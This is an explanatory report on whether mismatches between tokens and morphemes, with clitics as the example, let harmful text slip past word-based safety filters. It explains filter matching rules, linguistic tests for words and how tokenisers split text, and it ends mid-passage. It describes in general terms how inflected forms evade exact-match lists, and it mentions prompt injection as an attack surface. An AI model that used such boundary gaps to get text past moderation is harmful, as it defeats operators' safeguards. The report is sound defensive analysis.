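# Do mismatches between tokens and morphemes make safety filters easier to evade? The argument from clitics

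## The question and the argument behind it

Most language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, process text in short pieces called tokens rather than word by word. A separate program first cuts the text into these tokens. Companies that run such models often add safety filters, which are rules or models that decide whether to block or flag text entering or leaving an AI system. Some filters look for particular words, so they depend on a decision about where a word begins and ends.

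Linguists have found that decision hard, partly because of clitics, small elements such as the 's in "my friend's house" that attach to whatever word is next to them. This difficulty leads to two questions about safety. Can people get harmful text past a filter because the filter's units are not the units that carry meaning in language? Would a filter that used the meaningful units work better?

### A rule that blocks "cat"

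Suppose the owner of a forum for dog lovers wants no talk of cats and writes a rule that blocks the word "cat". The owner wants the rule to block "cats" and "cat's" but allow "concatenate". Which of these strings it blocks depends on how the software matches the word.

The crudest version searches for the letters c-a-t anywhere, so it blocks all three strings, including "concatenate". Wang's *Word boundary*, a programming lesson from Imperial College London, describes the same problem with a search for "red", which also matches "hundred" and "reddit".

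The usual fix is to search for whole words only. *Regular expression HOWTO*, Python's own guide to matching patterns in text, defines a word as a run of letters and digits, so a space or punctuation mark ends it. Its example pattern finds "class" in "no class at all" but not in "declassified" or "subclass". A rule for "cat" built the same way lets "concatenate" through, as the owner wants, but also "cats", which the owner wants to stop. It stops "cat's" only because an apostrophe is neither a letter nor a digit.

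Other software treats the apostrophe differently. Under the default word boundaries of Unicode, the international standard for encoding the world's scripts, an apostrophe between two letters is part of the word. "Can't" and "cat's" are each one word, so a whole-word search for "cat" misses "cat's". The standard describes the apostrophe as ambiguous (French "l'objectif" may count as two words) and presents its rules as a workable default, since no uniform set of rules handles every case in every language.

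| How the rule finds "cat" | "cats" | "cat's" | "concatenate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters anywhere | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| Whole words, by Python's definition | lets through | blocks | lets through |
| Whole words, by Unicode's defaults | lets through | lets through | lets through |
| What the forum owner wants | block | block | let through |

None of the three rules does what the owner wants. Researchers who count words face the same choice. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, kept "Tom's" as one unit. It stated its counting rules in full because such choices "change results quietly".

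### Morphemes, tokens and filters

The forum owner is looking for the piece "cat" with its usual meaning, whatever is attached to it. Linguists call such a piece a morpheme, the smallest piece of language that carries a meaning or a grammatical function. *Linguistic Inspired Graph Analysis* (2021) uses the same example, dividing "cats" into the morphemes "cat" and "-s", which marks the plural. The letters c-a-t in "concatenate" are not the morpheme "cat", because they come from a Latin word for a chain.

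Unlike the word "cat", affixes and clitics cannot stand alone. They differ from each other in what they attach to. An affix always attaches to roots of one class, where a root is a morpheme that names a thing, an action or a property. The past-tense "-ed", for instance, attaches to verbs. A clitic can attach to words of different classes. Haspelmath (2023), in *Types of clitics in the world's languages*, illustrates this with the English possessive, which follows a noun in "my friend's house", an adverb in "the lady I met yesterday's offer" and a verb in "the boy I like's new bike". The word a clitic attaches to is called its host. In the last example the host is "like", although the bike belongs to the boy.

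So "cats" ends in an affix and "cat's" ends in a clitic. The two endings sound alike, but the clitic is written with an apostrophe. The Python-style rule treats them differently because of that apostrophe and does not use grammatical information.

A token is one of the units into which a program called a tokeniser cuts text before a language model reads it. *Between words and characters* (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers long used tokens to approximate words, cutting mostly at spaces and punctuation. The match was imperfect even then, since "don't" could be a single token although it stands for two words, "do" and "not". With neural language models, the aim of approximating words faded. Today's tokens are often smaller than words and need not correspond to any linguistic unit. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024), a study of negative prefixes, found tokenisers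 that start "illogical" with the token "ill", which combines the prefix "il-" with the first letter of "logical" and also spells an unrelated English word.

Safety filters range from lists of words to trained models. The Amazon Web Services help page *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter that blocks exact matches to words and phrases supplied by the customer, both in users' prompts and in the model's answers. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail model, a trained classifier that checks prompts and responses against a safety policy. In this report, the reader is whoever receives the text after the filter, which is the language model if the filter checks a prompt and the user if it checks an answer.

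A filter can miss harmful text, as the forum's whole-word rule does with "cats" (which the owner considers harmful), or raise a false alarm by blocking harmless text, as the letters-anywhere rule does with "concatenate". Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both errors for a list of offensive words in several languages. In English, the list flagged 52.7% of harmless test sentences that resembled hate speech and missed 60.7% of hateful statements that contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. In Arabic, where the list covered little of the vocabulary, it flagged only 4.3% of the harmless sentences and missed all the hateful statements.

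Such misses happen because a hateful statement doesn't have to contain any marked word. The argument from clitics is about a narrower case, in which a listed word is present in some form but the filter fails to find it.

An evasion is a miss that someone causes on purpose with text that readers still understand. A forum member who knows the rule and writes "felines" has evaded it. Typing random letters is not evasion, because nobody can tell that the message was about cats.

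### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the argument goes as follows.

1. Clitics and affixes attach to their neighbours, so no simple test picks out words. Haspelmath (2011), in *The indeterminacy of word segmentation and the nature of morphology and syntax*, went through ten tests that linguists use and concluded that none of them, alone or in combination, yields the words that people write with spaces around them. Researchers who build language software have the same gap. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) notes that no single definition has won wide acceptance, and falls back on spelling.

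2. Tokenisers cut text by frequency and spelling, so tokens often match neither words nor morphemes. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, make this complaint about the common methods, whose boundaries in their view often reflect the statistics of the training text more than the structure of the language.

3. Some filters decide by looking for particular words or tokens. Amazon's exact-match list is one, and the forum owner's rule is a toy version of it.

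4. A harmful meaning can therefore appear in units that the filter does not recognise, although the reader understands it. On the forum, "cats" gets past a whole-word rule for "cat", and every member knows what the message is about.

5. A morpheme-aware filter would recognise it. Such a filter identifies stems (what is left of a word when the affixes come off), affixes and clitics before it decides. It would divide "cats" into "cat" and "-s", and "cat's" into "cat" and "'s". It would find "cat" in both and leave "concatenate" alone.

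Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims that one can check separately. Step 4 is an inference from them, and it differs slightly by type of filter. A filter that matches words is affected by the difficulty linguists have in defining a word, while a filter that looks for particular tokens is affected by the mismatch between tokens and morphemes. Step 5 is a prediction about a remedy.

The argument is an analogy between two literatures. It assumes that what makes words hard for a grammarian to define also makes them hard for software to police. In a 2011 article about grammar, not filters, Haspelmath asks whether there is really a division between morphology, which deals with the inside of words, and syntax, which deals with how words combine. That division is in doubt if nobody can say what a word is. The work on tokenisers and filters comes from computer science and has practical aims: smaller vocabularies,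 faster models and fewer harmful outputs.

No known author has made the argument in this form. The closest is *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, in which Alqahtani and colleagues argue that tokens often fail to line up with linguistic structure. Elsewhere in the paper they call tokeniser design "a hidden attack surface", and list adversarial token sequences, prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model will read) and lookalike characters from different scripts as dangers. They do not bring clitics into the argument or derive the security risk from the mismatch between tokens and morphemes. They describe the paper as mainly conceptual, with no new experiments.

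### Ordinary misses and deliberate evasion

The argument conflates two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether a filter misses ordinary inflected forms, such as plurals and possessives. The second is whether someone can deliberately exploit the filter's boundaries.

A filter can miss a word even when nobody is trying to evade it. *Denied words*, a help page for a chatbot product, explains that a denied word "crypto" will match in any mixture of capitals and with punctuation after it, but will not match "cryptography" or "encrypt". A student could therefore ask that chatbot about cryptography without triggering the filter or meaning to avoid it. Whether this counts as a miss depends on the operator's aim, since an operator who wanted to keep the chatbot off cryptocurrency tips would not want to block cryptography. A plural is a clearer case. According to Barking Iguana's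 *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, Amazon's word filter, given "competitor", misses "competitors". These are one person's study notes and a weak source for how the product behaves, but the example illustrates an ordinary miss. One can measure how common such misses are by running a list of normal word forms through a filter and counting those it fails to match.

To evade a filter, someone has to know or guess where it draws its boundaries and find a form it misses, and the reader still has to understand the result. A count of missed plurals is useful because it shows that gaps exist, but it doesn't show that anyone can find them at will or use them to get a chosen message through.

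The text alone often does not show whether someone was trying to evade a filter or using ordinary language. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (2021) studied posts from public online forums in which people used innocent-sounding words for other things. Its authors say they do not know whether anyone chose these words to get past moderators. A euphemism may be slang that a community uses anyway, in which case a filter that fails on it has missed ordinary speech.

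The distinction matters most for steps 4 and 5. Step 4 states that a harmful meaning "can" appear in units the filter does not recognise. One accidental miss of a plural makes that true, but the sentence is easily read as claiming that people can cause such misses whenever they like. Step 5 is ambiguous in the same way. A filter that divides "cats" into its morphemes handles the plural, but it may not stop someone who knows how the new filter works and looks for its boundaries. Similarly, the forum owner could fix the missed plural in a minute by adding "cats" to the list, but a member who has read the updated list could still pick a form that is not on it.

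## Why clitics and affixes defeat simple definitions of a word

Step 1 of the argument holds that no simple test identifies words, because clitics and affixes attach to their neighbours. For example, the English contractions "could've" and "couldn't" end in a shortened "have" or "not", attached to an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "could", "have" or "must"). Nearly everyone assumed that n't was a clitic until 1983, according to *Cliticization vs. Inflection*, which encodes the data from this debate in computer-checkable form. That year, the linguists Arnold Zwicky and Geoffrey Pullum argued that 've is a clitic but n't is an affix, as much a part of its verb as "-ed" is of "walked".

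### Six tests for 've and n't

Zwicky and Pullum based this on six tests, all of which van Gijn and Zúñiga (2014) list in *Word and the Americanist perspective*. The table states each test as a question. Many of the examples come from *Guided reading*, a textbook chapter that takes students through Zwicky and Pullum's 1983 paper.

| Test | 've | n't |
|---|---|---|
| A. Does it attach to many kinds of word? | Yes: "you've", "could've" | No: only to auxiliaries |
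| B. Are some combinations missing for no clear reason? | No | Yes: "mayn't" and, in most dialects, "amn't" |
| C. Do the sounds change irregularly? | No | Yes: "do" and "don't", "shall" and "shan't" |
| D. Does the meaning change irregularly? | No | Yes: "can't" and "mustn't" differ |
| E. Does it move with its host in a question? | No: "Could've you been there?" is not English | Yes: "Haven't you been there?" |
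| F. Can it follow another clitic? | Yes: "I'd've" | No: "I'd'ven't" is not English |

On all six tests, 've behaves like a clitic, while n't behaves like undisputed affixes such as the past-tense "-ed" and the plural "-s". Zwicky himself had argued that n't was a clitic before he looked at the evidence more fully.

Tests B, C and D check for quirks. If speakers learn "don't" as a ready-made item, it can have a vowel that nobody would predict from "do" and "not". If they attach 've to whatever word precedes it as they build a sentence, quirks are less likely to develop.

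The quirk in test D is that the relation between "not" and n't depends on the verb, so a speaker has to learn it verb by verb. "You can not go home", with heavy stress on "not", can mean either that you are free to stay away or that you are forbidden to go. "You can't go home" has only the second meaning. But "You must not go home" and "You mustn't go home" both forbid going.

Tests E and F depend on Zwicky and Pullum's assumption that speakers first build words, then arrange them into sentences, and attach clitics only at the end. On that assumption, "haven't" is already one word when a question moves it to the front, but "'ve" has not yet attached to "could". *Guided reading* points out that many linguists have since rejected a separate word-building stage. The contrast between "Haven't you?" and "Could've you?" is still a fact about English, but a linguist who rejects the assumption needs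 another reason to treat it as evidence about clitics.

Despite their score of six out of six, the tests do less well with the possessive 's, the usual textbook clitic. Haspelmath discusses examples from a later paper by Zwicky. In "anyone who likes children's ideas", meaning the ideas of anyone who likes children, 's attaches to the last word of a long phrase, as a clitic would. If "kids" replaces "children", the phrase becomes "anyone who likes kids' ideas", with one s-sound where there ought to be two. The possessive has merged with the plural ending inside its host, which is typical of affixes. So 's looks like a clitic on one test and an affix on another.

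Such mixed behaviour is common. Spencer and Luis, who call the six tests "celebrated and still important", report general agreement that many so-called clitics behave like affixes.

### Ten criteria for being a word

Linguists generally count clitics as words and affixes as parts of words, so a definition of a word has to separate the two. Haspelmath examined ten criteria for doing this in 2011. To define a word, a criterion must be necessary (every word meets it) and sufficient (nothing else does), and each of the ten fails at least one of these conditions.

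One popular criterion places a word boundary wherever a speaker could pause. But nobody pauses between a clitic and its host, so the criterion misses boundaries that linguists want. It would also split some single words. In Dalabon, a language of northern Australia, a speaker dictating one long word that means "he will get firewood" paused twice in the middle of it.

Another criterion is free occurrence, the ability to stand alone as a complete utterance. In 1933 the linguist Leonard Bloomfield used it to define a word as a minimum free form, which is a form that can stand alone and does not consist entirely of smaller forms that can also stand alone. "Here" and "money" are words by this definition, since either can answer a question on its own.

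The criterion, however, makes "firewater" a phrase, because "fire" and "water" can each stand alone, and "to Lagos" a word, because "to" cannot. Calling "to" a prefix, since other languages have prefixes with that meaning, would not solve the problem. "Take" cannot stand alone either, as it needs an object, so "take the money" would also be a single word. Haspelmath keeps only half of the criterion: anything that can stand alone is not an affix.

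The criterion most relevant to clitics is non-selectivity, which is test A again. Words combine with neighbours of many classes, while affixes are more selective. In Lezgian, a language of the Caucasus, the past-tense marker "-na" attaches only to certain verb stems, but "-ni", meaning "too" or "even", attaches to nouns, adjectives, verbs and whole clauses. Lezgian spelling joins both to the preceding word, and Haspelmath called both suffixes in his own 1993 grammar of the language, although "-ni" should be a word by this criterion.

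Some unselective markers cannot be words. Speakers of Òko, a language of Nigeria, usually express "in" by putting a high tone on the first syllable of a phrase, whichever word comes first, and a tone is not a word. It is also doubtful that the English possessive is a word, because it merges with the plural ending. If linguists treat such markers as parts of words, they can't use non-selectivity as proof that something is a word, and they then have no way to decide whether "-ni" is one.

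The other seven criteria have counterexamples too, all of them from Haspelmath.

| Criterion | The idea | A counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Words can change places, and parts of words cannot | In Chintang, a language of Nepal, prefixes can come in any order |
| Uninterruptibility | Nothing can come between the parts of a word | Nothing can come between "even" and "Kim" in "even Kim understands it" |
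| Non-coordinatability | "And" cannot join parts of words | "pro- and anti-war" |
| Anaphoric islandhood | A pronoun cannot refer to part of a word | "McCarthyites are now puzzled by him" |
| Nonextractability | Part of a word cannot move to the front of a sentence | Many whole words and phrases cannot move either, such as "lavishly decorated" in "I bought a lavishly decorated cake" |
| Irregular sound changes | These happen inside words, not between a clitic and its host | The Polish ending for "I" moves around the sentence like a clitic, but changes the vowel of "helped" when it attaches there |
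| Mismatches of form and meaning | Only inside words does one form carry two meanings, or two forms carry one | "Have eaten" expresses a single tense with two words |

Combining the criteria doesn't help much. Haspelmath compared nine studies, including Zwicky and Pullum's, that each combined several tests. Non-selectivity appeared in six, free occurrence in two, and no criterion in all nine. When tests disagree, linguists have to decide which ones matter less, and they don't all decide the same way. Haspelmath accepts that such studies have taught linguists a great deal about particular languages, but he objects that researchers can pick the tests that suit their conclusion, which leaves no common notion of a word for comparing languages.

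His own standard is questionable, though. He checks the criteria against the words that people write with spaces around them, even though he suspects that spaces have misled linguists. He argues that linguists may discover some other consistent unit, but would not want to call it a word if it looked nothing like a written one. That is reasonable, but when a criterion conflicts with the spelling, the fault may still lie with the spelling.

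### Asking speakers and looking at spaces

Speakers may not agree on what the words of their language are. The linguist Edward Sapir reported in 1921 that people with no experience of writing could dictate a text word by word without serious difficulty, but Haspelmath treats this as an anecdote. In the one experiment he knew of, a linguist named Peterson asked six speakers of Kharia, a language of India, to divide the same 12 Kharia sentences into words. The speakers, who could read and write Hindi, disagreed about the number of words in every sentence. Their answers ranged from one to four words for one sentence and from seven to ten for another.

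The sample was small, with only six people. They also knew how to put spaces between words in Hindi, so the experiment did not test intuitions unaffected by writing. But schooling in Hindi should, if anything, have given them a shared habit, and they still disagreed. English speakers would probably agree far more about an English sentence because they have all learnt the same spelling.

Spelling at least gives a definite answer, which makes it convenient for programmers. But European writers generally did not put spaces between words until about a thousand years ago, and Chinese and Japanese writers still do not. Where spaces exist, they do not follow grammar consistently. Germans write the infinitive marker "zu" ("to") separately in "zu gehen" ("to go") but inside the verb in "wegzugehen" ("to go away"), though it has the same function in both.

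Basque articles pose a similar problem. "The house" is "etxea", where the final "-a" means "the". In "etxe berria" ("the new house"), the "-a" is on the adjective "berri". Because the article goes on whichever word comes last, Haspelmath classifies it as a clitic, although Basque writers attach it like a suffix. He also classifies the Italian article as a clitic, but Italians write a space after it in "il libro" ("the book").

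As a result, a whole-word search for "etxe" ("house") in Basque text misses "etxea" ("the house") but matches "etxe berria" ("the new house"), simply because an adjective has been added. Both phrases are ordinary Basque, and nobody has tried to hide the word from the search.

Pronunciation gives another set of word boundaries. Van Gijn and Zúñiga describe the Dutch word "roodachtig" ("reddish"), which is grammatically a single word. Dutch words normally don't have two stressed syllables in a row, but "roodachtig" does, which makes sense if "rood" and "achtig" count as two words for stress. In Yidiny, an Australian language, the verb meaning "became red" is also one word grammatically, but its vowel lengths follow the pattern of two words.

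### A definition of "clitic" that needs no battery of tests

In 2023 Haspelmath proposed defining a clitic as a bound morph that is neither an affix nor a root, to avoid conflicts between tests. A morph is a minimal stretch of speech with a meaning, roughly a morpheme in its spoken form, and it is bound if it cannot stand alone as an utterance. Under this definition, a clitic differs from an affix only in that it is not restricted to roots of one class.

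Under this definition, the possessive 's is bound because it cannot be an utterance by itself. It is not a root because it does not name a thing, an action or a property. It attaches to nouns, verbs and adverbs, so it is a clitic rather than an affix. Its merger with the plural in "kids'" no longer matters, because irregular sounds are not part of the definition.

Haspelmath also leaves stress out of his definition of a clitic, although many linguists think of clitics as weak forms that depend on a stronger neighbouring word. He does so because affixes usually lack stress as well, and because a few unselective bound forms are stressed. One example is "too" in "she liked it, too", which is a clitic by his definition.

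The definition draws a sharp line between clitics and affixes, sometimes separating forms that are nearly identical. In Egyptian Arabic, the preposition meaning "with" always stands directly before the noun, so it is a prefix. In Standard Arabic, a word for "this" can come between the corresponding preposition and the noun, so that preposition is a clitic. Haspelmath himself finds at least one result unintuitive. English "dis-" attaches to an adjective in "dishonest", a noun in "disorder" and a verb in "disavow". If it has the same meaning in all three, the definition makes it a clitic. He accepts odd results in marginal cases to keep the rule clear.

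The most contentious result is that the object pronouns of Romance languages such as Spanish, French and Italian count as affixes under Haspelmath's definition. Linguists have usually called these pronouns clitics, and they are among the best-known examples. Spanish "te" ("you") comes before the verb in "te quiero" ("I love you"). In "I want to kiss you", it can follow the second verb ("quiero besarte") or precede the first ("te quiero besar"), but it is always next to a verb. This makes it an affix because Haspelmath requires only that an affix keep to one class of root and lets it appear on either side.

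The corresponding pronouns in Serbo-Croatian do fit his definition of clitics, because they take second position in the sentence whatever comes first. In one of his examples they follow the word for "why", and in another the word for "introduced".

Not everyone has adopted this classification. Marusic (2025), in *Clitics*, still counts the European Portuguese pronoun as a clitic, even in "dar-me-á" ("he will give me"), where it stands between the verb root and the future ending. The pronoun could not be a clitic there in Haspelmath's framework, because he does not allow an affix to stand outside a clitic. Marusic and Haspelmath agree about where the pronoun goes in the sentence but disagree about what to call it.

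For a filter, spelling matters more than whether a form is a clitic or an affix. Spanish writers join "te" to the verb in "quiero besarte" but write it separately in "te quiero besar", which means the same. A whole-word search for "besar" ("to kiss") therefore misses the first sentence and finds the second, however "te" is classified.

### Attempts to rescue the word

In 2011, Haspelmath found that linguists had no definition of "word" that worked for all languages. He proposed one in the same year as his definition of a clitic. By this definition, a word is a morph that can stand alone, or a clitic, or a root or compound together with its affixes. He designed this list of alternatives to match most of what linguists already call words, and so that everyone who applies it would get the same answer. He doesn't claim that it describes a natural unit of language, and he still thinks the general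 notion of a word may come from European spelling habits.

This is a serious reply to step 1, since it provides a test that is clear, if not exactly simple. But it would not help the owner of the dog forum. Under the new definition, "cats" is one word, a root plus an affix, while "cat's" is two, a root followed by a clitic. A filter that searched for the whole word "cat" would block "cat's", let "cats" through and leave "concatenate" alone. The Python-style rule already gives these results. The owner is looking for a piece of "cats", which is uncontroversially one word, so the problem does not come from uncertainty about what a word is.

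Other linguists treat the word as a category with blurred edges. As early as 1913, the English phonetician Henry Sweet called "the" and "a" half-words. Haspelmath replies that blurred edges are interesting only if most forms fall into distinct groups. Suppose many forms from many languages were placed on a scale from completely dependent to completely independent. If affixes clustered at one end and independent words at the other, with only a few forms in between, the traditional categories would describe something real despite the doubtful cases. If the forms were spread evenly, a linguist could just as well divide the scale into two parts or five.

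Statistics could in principle decide between these two pictures. In 2011 Haspelmath found no systematic evidence for bunching, and he explained why it would be hard to get. Measuring dependence as a number would require deciding how much weight to give each of the ten criteria, and linguists disagree about that. Independent words and phrases also form an open-ended set, so it isn't obvious what would count as a fair sample. A lack of evidence for bunching is weaker than evidence of an even spread, so the evidence could still turn out to favour the word, and Haspelmath leaves the question open.

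The most practically important reply is that each language has its own kind of word. Haspelmath cites several linguists who held this view, among them Andrew Spencer, who wrote that there "may be clear criteria for wordhood in individual languages" but no clear set for all of them. Haspelmath objects that "word" would then have as many meanings as there are languages, so a general theory of words would have no single subject. This objection matters a great deal to someone comparing Basque with Dalabon, but much less to someone dividing up English text.

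### What is left of step 1 within a single language

Haspelmath's 2011 argument is about comparison between languages, and he says it does not really affect the description of individual languages. The results for 've and n't support him, since all six tests agreed on both endings within English. The possessive 's is a harder case, but linguists disagree about its category, not its position. Those who call it a clitic and those who call it an affix both divide "cat's" before the apostrophe. A program can often find where to divide a text without determining which pieces are words.

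Some English forms do resist a clean cut. In "won't" the verb "will" has changed its vowel and lost its final consonant, and in "kids'" the possessive has no sound of its own. But such exceptions are few enough to write down. *Guided reading* notes that the complete list of auxiliaries that take n't fits on one page. A program can consult a list like that and give the same answer every time, even if a linguist would have preferred a different one. (Whether tokenisers divide n't at a sensible place is a separate matter, since they were not built to follow the grammar.)

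This kind of reliability comes from a shared convention. The Kharia speakers had none for their own language, and they disagreed. People who label text for a language project can agree in advance that the possessive is always a separate piece. Programs that automatically segment Hebrew and Arabic depend on conventions like this.

Step 1 is therefore right that no simple test identifies written words across languages, but clitics are only part of the reason. "Firewater", "pro- and anti-war" and "McCarthyites" contain no clitics, yet each is a problem for at least one criterion. The lack of a universal definition does not make an English filter unreliable, but it does give the operator of a multilingual filter a reason to check a whole-word rule in each language before reusing it, because Spanish pronouns and Basque articles can change a word's written form even in ordinary sentences.

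## How tokenisers divide words, and how often they match morphemes

According to step 2 of the argument, tokenisers cut text by frequency and spelling, so tokens often match neither words nor morphemes. Most tokenisers work in two stages. First, in pretokenisation, fixed rules cut the text into chunks, most about a word long. Then a statistical method divides each chunk into tokens, based on which strings were common in a large sample of text. Either stage can put a boundary in the wrong place. Fixed rules about apostrophes cut "don't" one letter too late, and the statistical method can divide "cats" as c|ats, where the bar marks a boundary.

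### The list of English contractions

Meister (2026) points out in *TokEval*, a suite of tests for tokenisers, that pretokenisation determines which strings can become tokens. In most designs, no token can cross a boundary set at this stage, so the statistical method cannot correct a badly placed boundary.

OpenAI has published the patterns that several of its tokenisers use for pretokenisation. The pattern for GPT-2 (2019) starts with a hand-written list of seven English endings: 's, 't, 're, 've, 'm, 'll and 'd. The same seven endings appear in the patterns for cl100k, which OpenAI's *tiktoken* guide identifies as the tokeniser for GPT-4, and o200k, the tokeniser for GPT-4o. *Peek2* (Zai and Klampanos, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 use pretokenisers like that of cl100k.

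The cl100k pattern is a list of alternatives. At each point in the text, the software tries them in order and takes the first that matches. The first alternative is an apostrophe followed by one of the listed endings, in upper or lower case. The next is a run of letters, optionally preceded by one character that is not a letter, digit or line break. That character is usually a space, so in the middle of a sentence the chunk for "cat" includes the space before it.

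In "don't", the first alternative fails at the "d", which is not an apostrophe. The second takes the letters "don" and stops at the apostrophe. The remaining 't is on the list, so the result is don|'t. But linguists divide the word as do|n't, because the negative ending is n't, whether it is called an affix, as Zwicky and Pullum called it, or a clitic. A model that uses cl100k never receives "n't" as a single token, however common it is.

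The other six endings on the list are all morphemes, and cl100k cuts before them just where a linguist would.

| Written form | After cl100k's rules | After o200k's rules | Morphemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat's | cat\|'s | cat's | cat\|'s |
| could've | could\|'ve | could've | could\|'ve |
| don't | don\|'t | don't | do\|n't |
| l'objectif (French, "the objective") | l\|'objectif | l\|'objectif | l'\|objectif |

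English clitics make it hard to define a word, but cl100k separates them easily because English writers put an apostrophe in front of them. French writers put the apostrophe after the article, and both OpenAI patterns then attach the apostrophe to the noun. Where writers use no apostrophe, as in Spanish "quiero besarte" or Basque "etxea", pretokenisation leaves the clitic or affix in the same chunk as the word it attaches to. Chinese and Japanese are written without spaces, so a chunk can be a large part of a sentence.

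The list can also match text that is not a contraction. Zai and Klampanos give the example of a text that opens with the question 'Does it work?' in single quotation marks. The opening mark and the capital D match the 'd of "I'd", so cl100k cuts the word as 'D|oes. This happens only where no space comes before the quotation mark, as at the start of a text or a line. After a space, the pattern groups the mark with the space and leaves "Does" whole. Zai and Klampanos call this a bug, but they reproduced it in their own faster version of the software because existing models were trained on text cut this way.

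The contraction list in cl100k is almost redundant. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of language models that differ only in their tokenisers, notes that a tokeniser called Tekken uses the GPT-4 pattern without the list and still separates contractions from the words before them. This works because the rule for letters allows one extra character in front, which can be an apostrophe, so it also matches 't. The list changes the outcome mainly in cases like 'Does, where it makes the split worse.

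In o200k the list of endings comes at the end of the rule for letters, so a word can keep one listed ending attached. "Don't", "cat's" and "'Does" therefore stay whole at this stage. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) gives "can't" as another example. Keeping the word whole makes the division do|n't possible, but the statistical stage decides whether it happens. *TokSuite* also describes tokenisers that always cut "he'll" into he|'|ll and never rejoin the pieces. An ordinary English contraction can reach a model as one, two or three tokens, depending on how a programmer chose to handle apostrophes.

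### Byte-pair encoding on thirteen words

The most widely used statistical method is byte-pair encoding, or BPE, which began in 1994 as a way to compress data. To build a vocabulary, the software splits a sample of text into single characters, or into the bytes that encode them. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring pieces occurs, merges the most frequent pair into a new piece, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose in advance, often 100,000 tokens or more.

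Suppose the sample consists of "cats" six times, "bats" four times and "cat" three times. The pair a+t occurs in every word, 13 times in all. The pair t+s occurs 10 times, c+a 9 times and b+a 4 times. So a+t merges first and becomes "at". On the second count, at+s occurs 10 times, c+at 9 times and b+at 4 times, so "at" and "s" merge into "ats".

| Merge | Count | "cats" | "bats" | "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
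| None yet | – | c\|a\|t\|s | b\|a\|t\|s | c\|a\|t |
| a+t | 13 | c\|at\|s | b\|at\|s | c\|at |
| at+s | 10 | c\|ats | b\|ats | c\|at |
| c+ats | 6 | cats | b\|ats | c\|at |
| b+ats | 4 | cats | bats | c\|at |
| c+at | 3 | cats | bats | cat |

After the second merge, "cats" is divided as c|ats. BPE only joins pieces, so it can't restore the boundary before the plural ending, and "cats" is not divided as cat|s at any stage. If the developers stop after the second merge, "cats" and "cat" share only the token "c". If they allow five merges, each word becomes a single token and the two share none.

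Small differences in frequency can change the outcome even when the grammar of the words is the same. If "cat" had occurred five times instead of three, c+at would have occurred 11 times and at+s 10 times, so the second merge would have produced "cat". "Cats" would then have been divided as cat|s, as a linguist would divide it.

To divide new text, the software starts from single characters again and applies the merges in the order it found them. With the two merges above, "rats" becomes r|ats.

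BPE finds many morphemes because common endings are common strings. OpenAI gives the example of "encoding", which BPE often splits into encod|ing. Because the "ing" token appears in many different words, a model can learn what the ending does. This is an advantage, but BPE makes "ing" a token only because it is frequent, and an equally frequent string with no grammatical function would become a token just as easily.

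### WordPiece and Unigram

WordPiece, which Google used for its language model BERT, also builds a vocabulary by merging pairs, but it ranks the pairs differently. In the usual description, a pair's score is the number of times it occurs divided by the product of the counts of its two parts. Two common pieces must therefore occur together more often than two rare ones to get the same score.

In the corpus of cats and bats, this removes the advantage of a+t. The pair occurs 13 times, but "a" and "t" also occur 13 times each, so its score is 13/(13 × 13), or 1/13. The pair b+a occurs only 4 times, but so does "b", so its score is 4/(4 × 13), also 1/13. All four pairs tie, and the software needs an arbitrary rule to choose between them. A real corpus would seldom produce such a tie.

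WordPiece also divides new text differently from BPE. It finds the longest token in the vocabulary that matches the start of the chunk, cuts there, and does the same with the remainder. If the vocabulary contains "cat" and "s" but not "cats", it divides "cats" into cat|s. By the same rule, it cuts "illogical" after "ill" if "ill" is the longest token that matches the start of the word.

Unigram works in the opposite direction, starting with a very large set of candidate strings and discarding most of them. Each candidate has a probability, and the probability of a way of dividing a word is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The software estimates these probabilities from the sample, removes the candidates whose removal least reduces the probability of the whole sample, and repeats until the vocabulary is small enough. It always keeps the single characters so that it can divide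 any word. For new text, it chooses the most probable division.

The 13 words show why this can give a different answer from BPE. After two merges, the BPE vocabulary was the single letters plus "at" and "ats". Another vocabulary of the same size would be the single letters plus "cat" and "bat". The comparison below takes a token's probability to be its share of all the tokens in the divided corpus.

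| Word | With "at" and "ats" | With "cat" and "bat" |
|---|---|---|
| cats | c\|ats: 9/26 × 10/26 = 0.13 | cat\|s: 9/23 × 10/23 = 0.17 |
| bats | b\|ats: 4/26 × 10/26 = 0.06 | bat\|s: 4/23 × 10/23 = 0.08 |
| cat | c\|at: 9/26 × 3/26 = 0.04 | cat: 9/23 = 0.39 |

Every word is more probable with "cat" and "bat", so this vocabulary is better by Unigram's criterion, and it happens to preserve the plural boundary. But Unigram uses no more information about grammar than BPE does. If there were room for a third long token, the whole words "cats", "bats" and "cat" would make the corpus even more probable, and the boundary would disappear again.

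Stephen and Libovický (2026), in *Evaluating Morphological Plausibility of Subword Tokenization via Statistical Alignment with Morpho-Syntactic Features*, trained Unigram, BPE and WordPiece tokenisers on real text in ten languages, with vocabularies of 2,000 to 80,000 tokens. Unigram generally scored better than the other two at matching morphemes, and small vocabularies usually scored better than large ones.

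### Counting the boundaries that match

Researchers measure morphological alignment by comparing the places where a tokeniser splits words with the morpheme boundaries in a reference list. Boundary precision is the share of the tokeniser's splits that fall on morpheme boundaries. Boundary recall is the share of morpheme boundaries where the tokeniser splits the word.

*Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025) illustrates precision and recall with "books", which has one morpheme boundary, book|s. A tokeniser that produces boo|k|s makes two cuts, one of them correct, so its precision is 1/2. It finds the only morpheme boundary, so its recall is 1/1. Cutting the word into its five letters would also give a recall of 1/1, but a precision of only 1/4. Recall alone is a poor guide because a tokeniser can get a perfect score by cutting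 everywhere.

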